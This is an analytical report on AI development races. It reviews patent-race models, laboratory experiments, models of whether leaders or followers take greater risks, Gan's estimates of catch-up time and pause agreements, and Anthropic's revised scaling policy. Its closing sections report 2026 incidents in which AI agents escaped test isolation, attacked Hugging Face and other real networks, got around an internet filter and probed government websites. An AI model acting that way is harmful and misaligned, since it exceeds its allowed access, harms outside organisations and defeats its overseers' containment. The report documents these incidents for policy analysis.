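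A firm two steps behind gives up because even if it sprints while the leader takes the cheap pace, it will still be one step behind in the next period. From there, its chance of catching up is worth no more than the cost of trying, so the position is worth nothing and the firm has no reason to spend money reaching it. A decent chance of winning through luck is not enough to keep a follower in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues write that followers "must have some hope of becoming the favorite to remain active".

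*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. The prize is worth 20, and the finish is 16 steps away. In each period, a firm can take one step for 0.2 or two for 0.8. The one change from the original model is that both firms gain a free extra step whenever both do research. If the firms start level, theory predicts that both will pay for two steps a period for six periods, spend 4.8 each and share the prize, which leaves each with 5.2. If one firm starts two steps ahead, theory predicts that the other will give up at once, and the leader will take one step a period for 14 periods and keep 17.2. The two-step lead more than doubles the length of the race, even though the leader starts closer to the finish.

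A follower will stay in the race from further behind if it has a chance of overtaking the leader. As the delay before firms see each other's work approaches zero, even the smallest lead drives the follower out, because the leader can respond to every move in time. A follower that can work in secret for a while may catch up before the leader reacts. In another version of the model, research has two stages, and a firm that trails in the first may, by luck, make the preliminary invention before its rival and become the favourite.

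Both conditions seem to hold in AI. Developers keep their best models private for months, and an unexpected advance in method can change who is ahead. AI races are therefore probably more like the cases in which rivals compete hard while they are close than the extreme case in which a tiny lead decides the race.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In their model, progress depends partly on luck, and the leader works harder than the follower. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. The follower's options matter too. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that can try a risky move stays in the race when it is not far behind.

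Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and innovation*, tested a similar idea on industry data. In their model, tougher competition pushes evenly matched firms to innovate but discourages firms that have fallen behind. Combined with changes in how many industries have evenly matched firms, these effects produce an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. They found strong evidence of this curve. The result supports the distinction between evenly matched firms and laggards only indirectly, because the study compared levels of competition rather than sizes of lead, and measured innovation rather than care.

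Patent models also make giving up look easier than it would be for a government. In these models, the follower quits because coming second earns nothing. A country that is second to AGI could still use AI in its factories and armed forces, so China might keep developing advanced AI even if it had no hope of taking the lead, although it would have less reason to rush. Companies are closer to the patent case, but they too can earn money from an AI model that isn't the best.

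### What happened in the laboratory

In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model by having volunteers play these races for money, and found only limited support for it. Investment mostly did not change with the gap as the model predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. Level players did invest more near the end of the race, but this may not support the model, because players in general invested more as they advanced.

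Kassab and Xie's experiment supported the theory more strongly. It tested a version of the Fudenberg model, in which progress doesn't depend on luck. In 470 races, 94 people chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. Effort was highest when rivals were level. In the longer races, it averaged 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. In the shorter races, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. The differences between positions grew in the second half of the sessions, as people gained experience.

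The differences seem smaller than theory predicts. In theory, once the gap reaches two steps, the follower quits and the leader slows to an effort of 1. The averages include gaps of one step, where some sprinting is rational, but they still suggest that many followers kept trying and many leaders kept hurrying. The followers gained little by persisting, since about 95% of players who started ahead won. If AI developers behave like these volunteers, a longer lead will reduce the pressure on the leader by less than the models predict.

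The two results don't directly conflict, because Zizzo's players faced uncertain progress and Kassab and Xie's did not. Progress in real AI research is uncertain, so Zizzo's discouraging result deserves at least as much weight as Kassab and Xie's. Neither experiment had participants choose between speed and safety.

Kassab and Xie describe another experiment, a 2005 study by Silipo, in which players could do their research jointly or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Closeness may therefore make an early agreement easier and a late sprint more likely.

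### Which assumptions carry the result?

In the Armstrong model, the team with the best score always wins, so a follower that cuts its safety by slightly more than Δ goes from certain defeat to certain victory. In Gan's model, a lead only improves the odds of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time. Labs still have an incentive to hurry, but its strength depends on decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. Halving decisiveness in Gan's three-lab example lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

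Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a leader with a lead of 0.8 can bring the risk down to zero alone, however careless the others are. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. With three labs, a lab that hurries takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. This gives labs a second reason to go too fast, although the contest for the prize is a much stronger one in the calibration. The shared risk also limits what one careful lab can achieve. If it slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry remains far from safe. A long US lead might make the leading American lab careful and still leave the world exposed to an accident in China or at a smaller American company.

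Developers in the Armstrong model choose only once how careful to be. Real developers watch each other for years, and they might hold back for as long as their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. Careful players give up some of their payoff and move at normal speed. Careless players move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and others may discover what they are doing. A third type starts carefully and then copies whatever its rival did in the last round. Over time, players imitate the strategies that do well.

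The outcome depends on how soon the race will end. If the final prize is near and large compared with the income from each round, carelessness spreads unless a setback is very likely. With a speed advantage of 50%, the players as a group do better by being careful once the chance of a setback is above 33%, but careful strategies prevail only when it is above about 78%. Between those two levels, carelessness takes over even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. Players who copy their rivals don't change this. In a long race, where the income from each round counts for more than the prize, careful and copying players can prevail if setbacks or discovery are likely enough.

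All the players in this model start level, so we can't use it to learn what a lead does. It does suggest that closeness to the finish matters as well as closeness to the rival, which fits the late sprints in the laboratory experiments. A six-month lead might leave room for restraint when AGI seems ten years away, but very little when it seems one year away. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The race can go on forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The firms find it harder to hold a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

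None of these models lets anyone attack. A follower can cut its safety, spend more, copy its rival or give up, but it can't sabotage a data centre or threaten a war. This omission makes a wide lead look good for the follower too. In the example with an enmity of 0.8, the follower's expected payoff rises from 0.05 when it trails by 0.2 to 0.15 when it trails by 0.6, and peaks at 0.2 when it trails by 0.8 or more. By this arithmetic, China should welcome a longer American lead, because the leader becomes more careful as the follower falls further behind, which makes both better off.

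The result assumes that enmity is fixed, so losing to a rival eight months ahead is no worse than losing to one a week ahead. But a government might think that a long lead would let the leader dictate terms, and enmity would then rise with the lead. If a lead of 0.2 went with an enmity of 0.4, and a lead of 0.4 with an enmity of 0.8, the risk of disaster would be 50% in both cases, so the larger lead would not make developers more careful. The follower's payoff would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and any attack that it expected to yield more than 0.1 would become worth considering.

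## When does the follower take the greater risks?

In the Armstrong model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a losing follower does no harm. But a government that is losing a race might deploy whatever it has, and if that system starts a war by mistake, both sides suffer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which either side can cause the disaster, and they reach a different conclusion about which gaps are dangerous. Their paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, so it may have had less outside review than the published models.

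### Waiting, deploying safely, or gambling

Two states compete for a decisive advantage, which goes to the first one that makes a new technology work. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of rising one level, so a follower can catch up or overtake by luck. Both states see both levels, and then each decides what to do:

- It can wait and hope to learn more.
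- It can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build.
- At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version, which it understands better.

A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail, in which case the race continues. The stronger version of the technology is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version gets the first chance to end the race. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides which state goes first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

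The payoffs are those of the Armstrong model with 1 subtracted from each. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e (where e is enmity), and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides.

Under the values behind one of the paper's charts, the follower faces a much higher chance of disaster than the leader does from an equally strong version. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1, and a level-1 version has a 14% chance of ending the race in each period, through either victory or disaster. For the follower, this is the newest version it can build, and the 14% consists of a 3% chance of victory and an 11% chance of disaster. The leader understands its own level-1 version much better, so it has a 13% chance of victory and a 1% chance of disaster.

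If the leader is using its weaker version and the follower waits, the race will probably end with the leader winning (93%) or causing a disaster (7%). With enmity at 0.5, waiting is worth about −0.54 to the follower. If the follower's own deployment ends the race, the result is a disaster 79% of the time, which makes deploying worth −0.79 on average, so the follower waits. With enmity at 0.9, waiting is worth −0.91, and deploying becomes the better option.

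These calculations ignore the small chance that either side learns something in the meantime. The next table includes that chance, at 1% per period, and shows the probability that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model with the same values. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues use the safest, so these figures are best cases.

| | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.9 |
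|---|---|---|---|
| Follower one level behind | 0% | 6.7% | 41% |
| Both at level 2 | 0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

At the lowest enmity, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology. At an enmity of 0.5, only a state at level 2 deploys anything, and it uses the weaker version. At 0.9, the follower takes a risk six times as high. If it then catches up, it switches to a safer system of the same strength, and the risk drops back to about 7%.

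With these values, a gap brings almost no benefit under moderate enmity and does great harm under high enmity. The benefit is larger in a narrow band of enmity around 0.15, where the leader also prefers to wait. There the risk is 3.4% with a gap and 6.8% without one.

### The formal conditions

Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They use the term low-tech performance for the chance that a level-1 version ends the race in a given period, which is 14% in the example. What matters is enmity multiplied by low-tech performance:

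1. If the product is no more than twice the disaster risk of the leader's weaker version, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and a gap and a tie are both free of risk.
2. If the product lies between that limit and a second, higher threshold, a tie is riskier than a gap.
3. If the product is above the second threshold, a gap is riskier than a tie.

In the example, the first limit is 0.02 and the second is about 0.11. Enmity of 0.5 gives a product of 0.07, and enmity of 0.9 gives 0.126.

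The first limit comes from weighing the risk of losing against the risk of disaster. When two level states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected payoff of −e/2. If one keeps deploying its weaker version, it will eventually either win or cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is the version's risk divided by low-tech performance, or about 7% here. Waiting is better as long as e/2 is less than that chance.

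The proof also requires the weaker version of the technology to be quite safe and the strongest version to be neither very safe nor very dangerous. If the strongest version were very safe, states that are level would use it too, and if it were very dangerous, even a desperate follower would avoid it. Knowledge must also grow either slowly enough or quickly enough. Stafford and colleagues tried many other values by computer and found a similar pattern in most of them.

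### Is a moderate gap the worst?

A follower gambles only if it badly wants to avoid losing and has something that might work. A very long lead could remove the second condition. Suppose the follower's best version has an 11.5% chance of ending the race instead of 14%, and its disaster risk is still 11%. Its chance of victory is then only half a percent per period, and it would rather wait even with enmity at 0.9. So under high enmity, the overall risk is about 7% when the two are level, 41% when the follower is behind but capable, and 8% when it is too weak to have much chance of winning. These results support the view that a moderate gap is the most dangerous.

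However, the main model has only one size of gap, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison between a moderate lead and a wide one. An extension of the model does, because its third level is no longer perfectly safe and the follower can trail by two levels. Stafford and colleagues found that the large gap was more dangerous than the small one when enmity and low-tech performance were both high. The benefit of a wide lead therefore depends on whether it makes the follower's technology useless. If a two-year-old hacking system could still shut down a power grid, a wider lead would leave the follower more desperate and just as capable of harm.

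A desperate follower can also make the leader less careful. In some of the model's equilibria, the leader deploys its strongest version to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state responsible, but Stafford and colleagues found the same overall pattern in that case, because both states still want to win.

Other models give the follower less power to do damage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the danger depends only on the more capable of two firms. A disaster becomes possible once that firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate, and the risk grows as the firm moves further past the threshold. A reckless follower therefore adds no danger of its own until it takes the lead. This assumption seems right for the loss of control over an AI more capable than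 any before it. The Stafford model fits military systems better when a state fields them before testing them properly. An automated warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack could start a war even if the other side's system is much better.

A moderate gap may also help if the two sides can bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the leader shares its older discoveries and the follower stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes. They liken it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. In one numerical example, the deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower only one behind would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little threat to keep sharing.

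This result holds only if the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are profitable enough that the follower would never drop out of the race. When ordinary advances are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because the follower gives up or accepts a deal. The two drafts are compatible because the first leaves out bargaining and the second leaves out the choice between safer and riskier versions. A moderate US lead could be dangerous if Washington and Beijing only compete, but useful if they negotiate.

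### Safer technology and bolder use

*Risk compensation* means taking more risks because an activity has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. In the Stafford model, risk compensation can cause a safety improvement to increase the overall danger.

The next table uses the same values as another of the paper's charts, with a leader at level 2, a follower at level 1 and enmity at 0.3. The leader's weaker version always has a 5% chance of disaster per use. The first column shows the chance of disaster each time a state uses the strongest version it can build, and the last column shows the chance, calculated from the model, that the race ends in disaster.

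| Risk of the strongest version | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, then use the weaker version if the follower catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses its weaker version and the follower waits, but both use the strongest if level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their strongest version at every stage | 17% |
| 6% | Both use their strongest version at every stage | 6% |

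Cutting the risk of the strongest version from 25% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because both states start to use it. Once both are using it, further cuts make a disaster less likely. But even when its risk falls to 6%, a disaster is still more likely than when it was too dangerous to use.

The sudden jumps arise partly because the model gives states only a few options and exact knowledge of the risks. Real governments disagree about the risks and would probably respond more gradually. Gan's model has a milder form of the same effect, in which labs race faster after they increase their safety work, but the extra safety still reduces the danger overall.

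Risk compensation is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are already more willing to use their most dangerous systems, so sharing safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until they can make a powerful system much safer, or work on a less powerful alternative that states could use instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had not fielded as of 2022 for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest safety improvement could persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remained.

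Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the minimum risk in the model. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as advice to manipulate the gap. A third country could in theory make the race safer by helping a frustrated follower catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower stops competing. But it might do more good by building trust between the two, or by persuading both not to pursue a dangerous technology.

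### An experiment on falling behind

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending in each round. When the race ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

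At the end of the race, a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from it, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time ran half that risk. Players who tied for first also faced this risk, but losers did not.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, those in the 60% and 90% groups both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this last difference, but the summary statistics are clear.)

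Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so their remaining findings are exploratory. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). For example, if both players were about level and had just chosen Safe, a player's chance of choosing Unsafe might be 50%. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, the player's estimated chance would be about 65%.

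The evidence about position is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. The coefficient was −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Without each player's first-round choice in the analysis, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

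The estimate also changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move. The coefficients (−0.296 and 0.466) sum to 0.17, so a player who was ahead and had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival was, if anything, more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play, but the link isn't significant. The data support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Leaders may choose Unsafe less often after both players chose Safe, but falling behind did not make people reckless in general.

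Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this result, so it isn't evidence that leaders are more reckless. Every player starts level and moves at least one step per round, so the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how someone would behave with a lead that came from better chips or more talented researchers, as much of the US lead does.

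Followers also have a simple reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the higher payoff from Unsafe in each round without risk. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that when the maximum risk is 90%, a player facing a reckless rival does best to deliberately stay half a step behind and let the rival take the risk. In the Stafford model, by contrast, the follower gambles because it might win, and its failure can ruin both sides. An experiment to test this idea would need a disaster that harms every player, a real penalty for losing and players who start at different distances from the finish.

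### Would a government gamble?

People's tendency to match a rival's risk-taking probably carries over to governments better than the effect of being ahead or behind. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often copy their opponent's last move in other kinds of repeated games too. But the players in their study saw every choice the rival made, while governments have to guess. A state that wrongly believes its rival has abandoned caution might abandon its own, whatever the size of the gap between them.

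Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia's heavy investment in tactical nuclear weapons may be a case of a state accepting more danger because it fears falling behind. They don't test this, and leading states have also taken such risks. When the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use them if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that a foolish decision further down the chain of command could start a nuclear war.

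China's position in the model depends on two things that nobody has measured: how bad Chinese leaders think it would be to come second, and whether a system several months behind the best could win anything decisive. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI for industry and public services, as Brookings suggests, their enmity in the model's sense may be moderate, and they would have little reason to field an untested system. A decisive success also seems unlikely for now with a model like Kimi K3, which got about halfway through the simulated attack that the best American models nearly finished. But if Beijing came to see the American lead as a threat to its security while its own systems kept improving, it would move toward the case in which the follower takes the greater risks, unless it chose to attack the leader's programme instead.

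## How much time does a lead buy, and is it spent on caution?

A government that wants its developers to slow down needs to know how long they could stop before a rival caught up. That time depends on more than the size of the lead, because a follower may slow down too once it has less to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates the catch-up time from two sources of progress. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Gan assumes that learning from the leader's work, which he calls diffusion, also closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month.

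### Deriving catch-up time

Let G₀ be the gap in capability at the moment the leader halts.

1. From then on the gap, G, shrinks each month by a + δG. The first part stays the same, and the second gets smaller as the gap closes.
2. After t months the gap is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
3. The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a.
4. Let u = δG₀/a, which is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from own research at the time of the halt. Catch-up time is then ln(1 + u)/δ.

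The hypothetical follower from the start of this report was 12 points behind and gained 0.4 points a month from its own research and 1.6 from copying. So δ is 1.6/12, or about 13% of the gap per month, and u is 4. The catch-up time is ln 5 divided by 0.133, or 12.1 months.

| Months after the leader halts | Gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
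| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The follower closes 70% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its raw lag was G₀/(a + δG₀), or six months here. The ratio of catch-up time to raw lag is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is 1 for a follower that learns nothing from the leader and rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

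The AI Futures Project proposed a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. Gan worked backwards to the amount of diffusion that would make both true, so he didn't measure that a six-month lead is worth 12 months. In the simple version above, diffusion must supply 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight. In his full simulation, where compute also grows and better models speed up research, the fitted share is 81% and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

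The defences against distillation that American companies put up in 2026 may provide a partial test. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of China's progress, losing much of it should slow Chinese developers sharply. If they keep close to their old pace, the four-fifths estimate is too high and the 12-month estimate is too long. The test is only partial because developers also learn from published papers and from each other's staff.

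A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 0.4 points a month in the example. A leader that slowed from 2 points a month to 1 would therefore stay ahead, but the gap would shrink toward 4.5 points. The catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about seven, leaving the leader much less time to react if something went wrong.

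### Six months ahead of whom?

Two leads of the same length can give the leader very different amounts of time. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how it makes progress. The last two columns show how a pause by both countries affects catch-up time.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time now | After a 12-month mutual pause | After a 24-month mutual pause |
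|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| None (as much compute as the leader) | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A six-month lead gives the leader about a third as much time when the follower has equal compute as when the follower mostly copies.

The first row is probably too favourable to the United States. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower whose own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's speed has the equivalent of 1.7% of the leader's compute. Published estimates put China's compute at between a sixteenth and a fifth of America's, which would give it 0.25 to 0.45 of America's research speed, close to the second and third rows. On that basis, a six-month lead would buy about seven and a half to nine months. This assumes that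 both countries spend the same share of their compute on research and use it equally well, and Chinese labs may well do worse on both counts. If the true lead is seven or eight months, it would buy roughly nine to 12 months at the same relative speeds.

### Why the time runs down during a mutual pause

A joint pause freezes the gap in capability but not the supply of chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that secretly restarts after a two-year pause therefore has the same capability as before but four times the research capacity, and it catches up in 5.7 months. Tests of the two countries' models just before the restart would show no change in the lead.

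An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can become too slow later. Suppose inspectors take ten months to detect cheating. If the follower started cheating when the pause began, it would need 12 months to succeed, so inspectors would find out with two months to spare. If it started in month 12, it would need only 8.6 months, and inspectors would find out too late.

To estimate how long an agreement could last, Gan reuses the payoffs from the pause game described earlier. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. He adds inspectors who may catch a cheating country before it draws level, in which case the other side restarts and both get 1.0. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, cheating yields no more than complying, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. But inspections cost money,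 and the shorter the catch-up time, the faster inspectors must work to reach that 32%. With Gan's assumed costs, inspections are worth paying for only while catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which is the case until month 18.9 of the pause.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. If both sides also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Gan describes these dates as conditional on his inputs and does not offer them as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

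Countries with equal capability have a harder time reaching an agreement. A country that cheats by advancing in secret immediately takes the lead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead would not be decisive. In the model, no agreement can start if six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, but one can last until month 12.4 if 12 months of such progress are needed.

This seems to favour a wide lead, but a wide lead may also make the follower less willing to cooperate. In Gan's main example, each side expects half of the control over the outcome if they race. If the leader expects 55% instead, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more reason to cheat, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. A longer lead would probably raise both the catch-up time and the leader's expected share. These effects work against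 each other, and the model doesn't connect them, so we can't use it to determine which would be larger.

### Slowing the follower and slowing at home

Extra time does little good by itself. In Gan's simulation, two countries racing at full speed face an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers that chance to 29% if the leader moves its research compute into safety work, but only to 71% if it gives the compute to paying customers.

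The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for 12 months regardless of whether it loses the lead, and if it pauses for as long as it can without losing it.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
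| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

The second and third rows represent restrictions on chips, and the last represents better protection of the leader's methods. Protection looks more effective here partly because Gan tests a bigger change. When catch-up time is twice the raw lead, small cuts of equal size have about the same effect, and cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months. Gan doesn't model what any of these measures would cost or whether they would work.

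Halving diffusion lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points. About seven of those points come from the longer pause, so the leader gets most of the benefit only if it uses the added time to be careful.

Rules that slow developers at home can backfire in this model. One rule is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the estimated danger below a limit. Another requires researchers to use AI systems that are several months old, so that the newest system doesn't speed up work on its successor. The next table gives the chance of catastrophe under each rule.

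| | Leader alone | Follower also racing | Follower racing, and danger continues after one side finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75% | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 68% | 87% | 97% |

Both rules take effect mainly late in development, when models are most dangerous. The leader then spends longer at that stage while an unregulated follower catches up, and under the ceiling the follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the risk falls to 41%.

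The middle column makes the strong assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the most advanced system. Gan suggests that the winner might intervene to protect everyone. The last column drops that assumption, and neither rule then makes the danger greater than it would be with no rule. The leader can still reduce the risk by acting alone. Its 12-month safety pause leaves the risk at 94%, and spending 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety leaves it at 86%. Cutting the capability share to 0.85% lowers the risk to 67%, but the leader then finishes with almost no lead. With the 12-month pause, the risk falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47% if the follower keeps its own slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. If the danger continues after one side finishes,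 sharing safety research may help more than a longer lead.

### What the numbers rest on

The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time, the 18-month period of rapid progress and the 75% risk are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan makes assumptions about how fast compute grows, how much extra compute speeds up research, how much more slowly the follower learns about safety, and the cost of inspections. His takeoff model comes from an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). If the period of rapid progress lasted 36 months at full speed, the best pause the leader could make alone would leave a 49% risk, compared with 29% in the main case.

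Gan also discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output. The catch-up formula takes four lines of algebra, which readers can check by hand, but the percentages are harder to check because they come from the code. The qualitative results, that copying fades as the gap closes and that growing compute shortens the time to respond, deserve more confidence than the percentages.

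### A company policy that depends on a lead

Anthropic's safety rules show how one developer thinks about using a lead. The original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, called for a temporary pause in training if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

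Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes an argument similar to that of the race models. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the company will now adopt the stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so a longer US lead over China would not by itself give Anthropic a clear lead.

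Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the change besides competition. It said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest security standards without government help. A longer lead would allow more time for testing, but it wouldn't give a company the expertise of a security service.

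The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones, although he accepts that it gave people a different impression. Anthropic clarified in an April update that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). The rewrite therefore removed an obligation that might not have held, and left the company to decide at the time whether to pause.

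A leader may also use its time to get further ahead instead of being more careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months, warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. But it also says that a lead in AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and so widen the American advantage across military technology.

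### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, the two leading American developers stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how a swarm of its AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

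Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that badly configured tests had let Anthropic's models break into real networks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI began another pause in September. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government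 websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place, so this pause is more open-ended than August's.

### Did the lead or the incidents cause the pauses?

The incidents explain the American companies' pauses better than the optimistic view that their lead over China gave them time to pause. Each pause followed a particular failure and covered the kind of work in which the failure had occurred, such as hacking tests, reinforcement learning or the use of tools. The US lead was about as long in the spring as in August, so it can't explain the timing.

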